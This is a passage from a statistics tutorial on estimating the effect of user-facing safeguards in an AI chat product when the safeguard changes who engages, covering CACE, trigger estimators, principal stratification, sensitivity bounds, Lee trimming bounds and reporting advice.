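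The same division applies to COPERS, where 83% of the people offered a course attended at least one session. It changes the ITT estimate from −1.0 point to −1.2 and widens the confidence interval from (−4.9 to 3.0) to about (−5.9 to 3.6). Dividing by the attendance rate scales the estimate and its uncertainty equally, so an interval that includes zero still includes zero. In the health-advice test, a CACE analysis would still need as many users as an ITT analysis, 20 times as many as a valid mITT analysis.

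Analysts who want to adjust for users' characteristics usually calculate the CACE by two-stage least squares. The first regression predicts whether each person took the treatment from their assigned arm and characteristics. The second predicts the outcome from that prediction and the same characteristics. Emsley warns that the standard errors need correcting if the analyst runs the two regressions by hand, though standard software does this automatically. The method also assumes that nobody would take the treatment only if assigned to the control arm, which is certain when controls have no access to the treatment.

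CACE can give the correct effect when mITT is biased. In Case 3, mITT made a useful check look harmful by 1.2 points because the notice had attracted high-risk people. Dividing the ITT difference of −0.45 points by the share of the safeguard arm that received the check (25%) gives −1.8 points, the correct effect on everyone who would engage if they had the safeguard.

It breaks when the safeguard affects people who never engage. If d is the average effect on them and π is the share of users who engage, the calculation gives

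true effect on engaged users + d × (1 − π)/π

The multiplier on d is about 0.3 in Emsley's trial, but it is 19 when only 5% of users engage. An effect on never engagers that is too small to detect can then produce a bias larger than the effect being estimated. In the earlier home-screen example, where false reassurance raised never engagers' risk by 0.2 points, the multiplier is 4, so the calculation gives −0.2 points instead of −1.

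### The one-sided trigger estimator

CACE rescales the ITT estimate without making it more precise. Deng and colleagues instead keep the ITT effect as the target and use non-engagers to remove noise from the estimate. Their method suits opt-in features, for which the control arm has no record of engagement.

It relies on a comparison that should show no effect. Non-engagers in the treatment arm used the same product as their unknown counterparts in the control arm, so any difference between those two groups is due to chance. The same chance difference also distorts the ITT estimate, and the analyst can subtract it. The calculation has four steps:

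1. Using the treatment arm, fit a model that predicts who engages from characteristics recorded before the test.
2. Apply the model to the control arm, and give each control user i a weight wᵢ equal to their predicted chance of *not* engaging.
3. Calculate τ₀ = (average outcome of non-engagers in the treatment arm) − (ΣwᵢYᵢ / Σwᵢ), where the sums run over all controls.
4. Calculate the adjusted estimate, **Δ − θτ₀**, where Δ is the ordinary ITT difference and θ = Cov(Δ, τ₀)/Var(τ₀).

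This choice of θ minimizes the variance, leaving 1 − ρ² times the original, where ρ is the correlation between Δ and τ₀.

The adjusted estimate is unbiased if τ₀ would average zero over many repetitions of the experiment. An analyst can test whether τ₀ is further from zero than chance would explain. If it is, the model probably omits something that affects both engagement and the outcome.

Deng and colleagues applied the method to an experiment with 2.5 million users, in which 5% of the treatment arm activated a new feature. The outcome was the number of conversions.

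| Estimate | Reduction in variance | p-value for the test that τ₀ averages zero |
|---|---|---|
| ITT, adjusted for 31 pre-experiment characteristics | 8.5-fold | Not needed |
| One-sided trigger estimate, first version | 125-fold | 10⁻³⁴ |
| One-sided trigger estimate, second version | 58.8-fold | 0.485 |

The first version failed the test overwhelmingly. For the second, they added two measures of how active users were during the experiment and chose weights that made the controls resemble the treatment arm's non-engagers. Using data from during the experiment is normally a mistake because the treatment may have changed it, but neither the controls nor the non-engagers had the feature. The final reduction was nearly 60-fold, including the 8.5-fold reduction from ordinary adjustment.

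Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the test has little power to detect small biases, and they expect analysts to add variables until τ₀ passes, which makes a pass even less informative. In one of their simulations, they left out a characteristic that mattered, and the average estimate was 0.0797 instead of 0.0750. This was only 6% too high, but the standard error was so small that a 95% confidence interval would have contained the true value only about a third of the time.

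In a safeguard test, τ₀ also moves away from zero if the safeguard really affects non-engagers. In the home-screen example, τ₀ would average +0.2 points. With θ at 0.8, the adjusted estimate would be −0.04 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.2 points, which hides the harm to people who never engage. If the analyst noticed that τ₀ was too high and balanced the groups on how often users discussed symptoms in the ordinary chat, the balancing could remove the evidence of harm, and τ₀ might then pass the test. Analysts should therefore use the method only if they have other grounds for ruling out an effect on non-engagers, and they should also report the unadjusted ITT estimate.

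### Reweighting by predicted engagement

Sometimes the log shows who engaged in both arms, but the arm influenced their decision. Hayden, Pauler and Schoenfeld (2005), in *An Estimator for Treatment Comparisons among Survivors in Randomized Trials*, proposed a way to estimate the effect on people who would survive in either arm, and it works the same way for always engagers. Emsley's version of the procedure amounts to the following:

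1. Fit a model of who engages in the safeguard arm, using characteristics recorded before the test, and use it to predict each control user's chance of engaging if they had the safeguard.
2. Do the same in the other direction.
3. Drop everyone who didn't engage in their own arm.
4. Compare the arms, weighting each remaining user by their predicted chance of engaging in the *other* arm.

Users who would probably have engaged in either arm then get more weight. The method assumes that, among users with the same recorded characteristics, engaging in one arm is unrelated to engaging in the other. It also assumes **principal ignorability**, which here means that, among users with the same recorded characteristics who engage in a given arm, always engagers have the same average outcome as those who would engage only in that arm.

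These assumptions fail in Case 1. Suppose again that users who have mentioned a long-term illness make up 60% of the people the warning deters and 20% of everyone else.

| | Users per arm | Engaged, control arm | Incidents among them | Engaged, safeguard arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned an illness | 2,200 | 700 | 80 | 400 |
| Did not | 7,800 | 1,800 | 120 | 1,600 |

Each ill control user gets a weight of 400/2,200, or 18%, and each of the others gets 1,600/7,800, or 21%. The weights are so similar that the control arm's risk falls only from 8.0% to 7.9%. The safeguard arm's risk is 5% whatever the weights, so the estimated effect is −2.9 points, barely closer to the true effect of zero than the −3 from plain exclusion.

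The first assumption is badly wrong here. It implies that only 18% of the ill users who engage without the warning would also engage with it, but the true figure is 57% (400 out of 700). An analyst who knew that no user engaged only because of the warning could weight ill users by 57% and the others by 89% (1,600 out of 1,800), which would give an estimate of −2.6 points.

The remaining error arises because the principal ignorability assumption fails. Among ill users who engage without the warning, those the warning would deter have a 20% risk and the others have a 5% risk. Recorded illness doesn't capture that difference, so no weighting based on recorded illness can remove the bias.

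### The case against these assumptions

Vansteelandt and Van Lancker (2024) argue in *Chasing Shadows* that assumptions of this kind are often certain to be false. Independence between the arms would hold only if the recorded characteristics included every lasting influence on a person's behaviour. They point out that statisticians would hardly ever treat two measurements of one patient, taken months apart, as unrelated. Measurements of the same patient at the same moment under two treatments should be even more closely related.

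They also object that the assumption fails when the treatment has no effect on engagement, because each user's engagement is then the same in both arms rather than independent between them. Plain exclusion is valid in exactly this situation. The problem is smaller in practice than it sounds, because reweighting would still compare similar people in the two arms, but it would give extra weight to the kinds of user who engage most often.

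Their criticism of principal ignorability has two parts. The first is that some versions of the assumption compare people who follow a treatment with people who don't, and these versions fail whenever following the treatment affects the outcome. This applies less to always engagers, because the method compares them only with others who engaged in the same arm. The second, which applies fully, is that unrecorded personality traits and habits can influence both whether people stick with a treatment and how they fare. Similarly, unrecorded distress could affect both whether users heed a warning and whether they come to harm.

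Vansteelandt and Van Lancker conclude that researchers should weigh how well an estimand fits their question against whether they can estimate it under believable assumptions. When a safeguard changes who engages, this trade-off favours the effect on all users, or on everyone who reaches the entrance, over the effect on always engagers.

### Varying the assumptions

An analyst who still wants the effect on always engagers can use a sensitivity analysis to show how much the estimate depends on their assumptions. The analysis usually starts with **monotonicity**, the assumption that the safeguard changes engagement in only one direction. For example, if a warning can deter people but never attract them, there are no safeguard-only engagers.

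Tong, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric principal stratification analysis beyond monotonicity*, replace this all-or-nothing assumption with an odds ratio:

θ = (always engagers × never engagers) / (safeguard-only engagers × control-only engagers)

(This θ is different from the one in the trigger estimator.) A value of 1 means that engagement in one arm is unrelated to engagement in the other, as Hayden and colleagues assume. As θ grows, people behave more alike in the two arms, and monotonicity corresponds to an infinite θ. An earlier method, in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, uses the ratio between the sizes of the two one-arm groups. The observed engagement rates limit that ratio, whereas the odds ratio θ can take any value from zero upwards.

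For given engagement rates p1 and p0 in the safeguard and control arms, each θ other than 1 implies a share of always engagers:

share = [S − √(S² − 4θ(θ − 1)p1p0)] / [2(θ − 1)], where S = 1 + (θ − 1)(p1 + p0)

At θ = 1, the share is simply p1 × p0. In Case 2, 2,500 of 10,000 users engaged in each arm, which gives these results:

| θ | Always engagers | Users in each one-arm group |
|---|---|---|
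| 1 | 625 | 1,875 |
| 20 | 1,736 | 764 |
| 56 (the true value) | 2,000 | 500 |
| Infinite | 2,500 | 0 |

The analyst calculates these shares separately for users with different characteristics, weights engaged users by their chance of being always engagers, and repeats the analysis over a plausible range of θ.

In simulations with 500 people and a true θ of 0.5, Tong and colleagues found that when they wrongly assumed monotonicity but got every other part of the model right, 95% confidence intervals for the effect on always-engagers contained the true value only 11.5% of the time. Wrongly assuming θ = 1 gave 89% coverage. Using a finite θ when monotonicity held did less damage, especially if θ was large.

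They also reanalysed a trial of 549 patients on ventilators, which compared two levels of air pressure in the lungs. The outcome was how soon patients went home, which is undefined for those who died. Among patients who would have survived at either pressure, the higher pressure shortened the time to going home by about 2.5 days if θ was 0.05 and by about 0.8 days if θ was 20.

That range would be too low for most software tests, because people who press a button in one arm will usually press it in the other. Even Case 2, with 500 users in each one-arm group, has a θ of 56.

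The method also still assumes principal ignorability. If the company has recorded no characteristics in Case 2, every θ gives the same wrong estimate of −3.8 points, because all engaged users in an arm get the same weight. A sensitivity analysis that varies only θ could therefore look reassuring even though the estimate is badly biased.

Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, address this gap by limiting how far the average outcomes of two strata can differ. They imagine an unrecorded trait that is up to R₁ times as common in one stratum as in the other and that changes the average outcome by a factor of up to R₂. The ratio between the two strata's averages then can't exceed

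B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

Principal ignorability corresponds to B = 1. The table applies their formulas to Case 1, assuming that the warning attracts nobody and that the company has recorded no user characteristics.

| Largest allowed ratio of risks, B | Always engagers' risk without the warning | Effect of the warning on them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | −3 points |
| 2 | 6.7% to 8.9% | −3.9 to −1.7 points |
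| 4 | 5.0% to 9.4% | −4.4 to 0 points |
| No limit | 0% to 10% | −5 to +5 points |

The apparent benefit disappears only if deterred users have at least four times the risk of the others. If R₁ and R₂ are equal, each has to be about 7.5 to produce such a gap. A gap that large would be surprising for most product features, but it is quite possible for a warning aimed at people in crisis, so the company should treat the benefit as unproven.

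### Trimming bounds

The last row of the table gives worst-case limits, which require no assumption about how risky the deterred users are. Chen, Harhay and Li trace such limits to Zhang and Rubin's *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification* (2003), which studied outcomes that are undefined for some people. Lee's *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009) developed a simple trimming procedure for a similar problem in evaluating Job Corps, a large American job training programme. Wages exist only for people with jobs, and the training could affect who had one.

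The inputs are the number of engaged users in each arm and their outcomes. In Case 1, with no safeguard-only engagers, the calculation goes as follows:

1. All 2,000 engaged users in the safeguard arm are always engagers, and their risk is 5%.
2. The control arm has 2,500 engaged users, so 500 of them (20%) must be people whom the warning would have deterred.
3. If those 500 had all 200 of the control arm's incidents, the always engagers had none, and their risk was 0%. The warning then raised it by 5 points.
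4. If the 500 had no incidents, the always engagers had all 200, and their risk was 10%. The warning then lowered it by 5 points.

When the outcome is a score rather than a yes or no, the analyst removes the highest 20% of control scores and compares the average of the rest with the safeguard arm's average. The analyst then repeats the comparison using all the control scores except the lowest 20%.

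The range from −5 to +5 contains the true effect of zero, but the company can't tell from it whether the warning helps. The range also doesn't account for chance, so a real analysis needs a confidence interval around each end.

Trimming works much better for common outcomes than for rare ones. In the earlier example where the warning deterred only 130 of 2,500 people, the range for incidents is still −1.1 to +4.4 points, because those 130 could account for nearly all of the 144.5 expected incidents. For a bell-shaped questionnaire score with a standard deviation of 10, removing the top or bottom 5% changes the average by only about 1.1 points, so a 2-point improvement would still be an improvement after trimming.

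Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. *Better Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) uses many of them at once and requires monotonicity to hold only among people with the same characteristics. Semenova finds that the original, stricter assumption fails for Job Corps itself. The relaxed version would suit a notice that deters people with an illness and attracts healthy ones, as long as it never does both within one group. In Case 1, though, splitting users by recorded illness leaves the range at −5 to +5, because the deterred users in each group outnumber the incidents and could still account for all of them.

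Without any form of monotonicity, the bounds may be useless. If only a quarter of users engage in each arm, the data can't rule out that no user would engage under both arms, in which case there are no always engagers.

### What to report

The list below adapts Kahan and colleagues' reporting advice to a safeguard test and adds the counts, a sensitivity analysis and the ITT result. Heinrich and colleagues also want researchers to justify such exclusions in trials of online therapy.

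1. **Estimand.** State whose effect the test estimates, for example "the effect of the second-model check on questionnaire scores after a month, among users who would press the health-advice button in either arm".
2. **Trigger.** Name the logged event that admits a user, say whether only its first occurrence counts, and explain where the code records it in each arm. State that the analysis excludes everyone without that event.
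3. **Counts per arm.** Give the number of users assigned, engaged and analysed, with the planned split and the p-value of the mismatch test. Compare the engaged users' earlier characteristics too.
4. **Reasons for assuming that engagement is independent of the arm.** State the assumption that nobody would engage in only one arm. Then list everything that could differ before the trigger, including notices, loading times, downloads and system prompts, and explain why none of it could affect who engages. Equal counts are not a sufficient reason.
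5. **Sensitivity.** Report how many one-arm engagers, and how large a difference in their outcomes, would reverse the conclusion. If the analysis uses CACE, weights or bounds instead of plain exclusion, state the assumptions behind them.
6. **ITT alongside.** Give the difference between all users as randomised, with its confidence interval, even if it is too imprecise to settle the question. For an outcome that exists only for engaged users, explain why there is no ITT figure, and report a related outcome that every user has.
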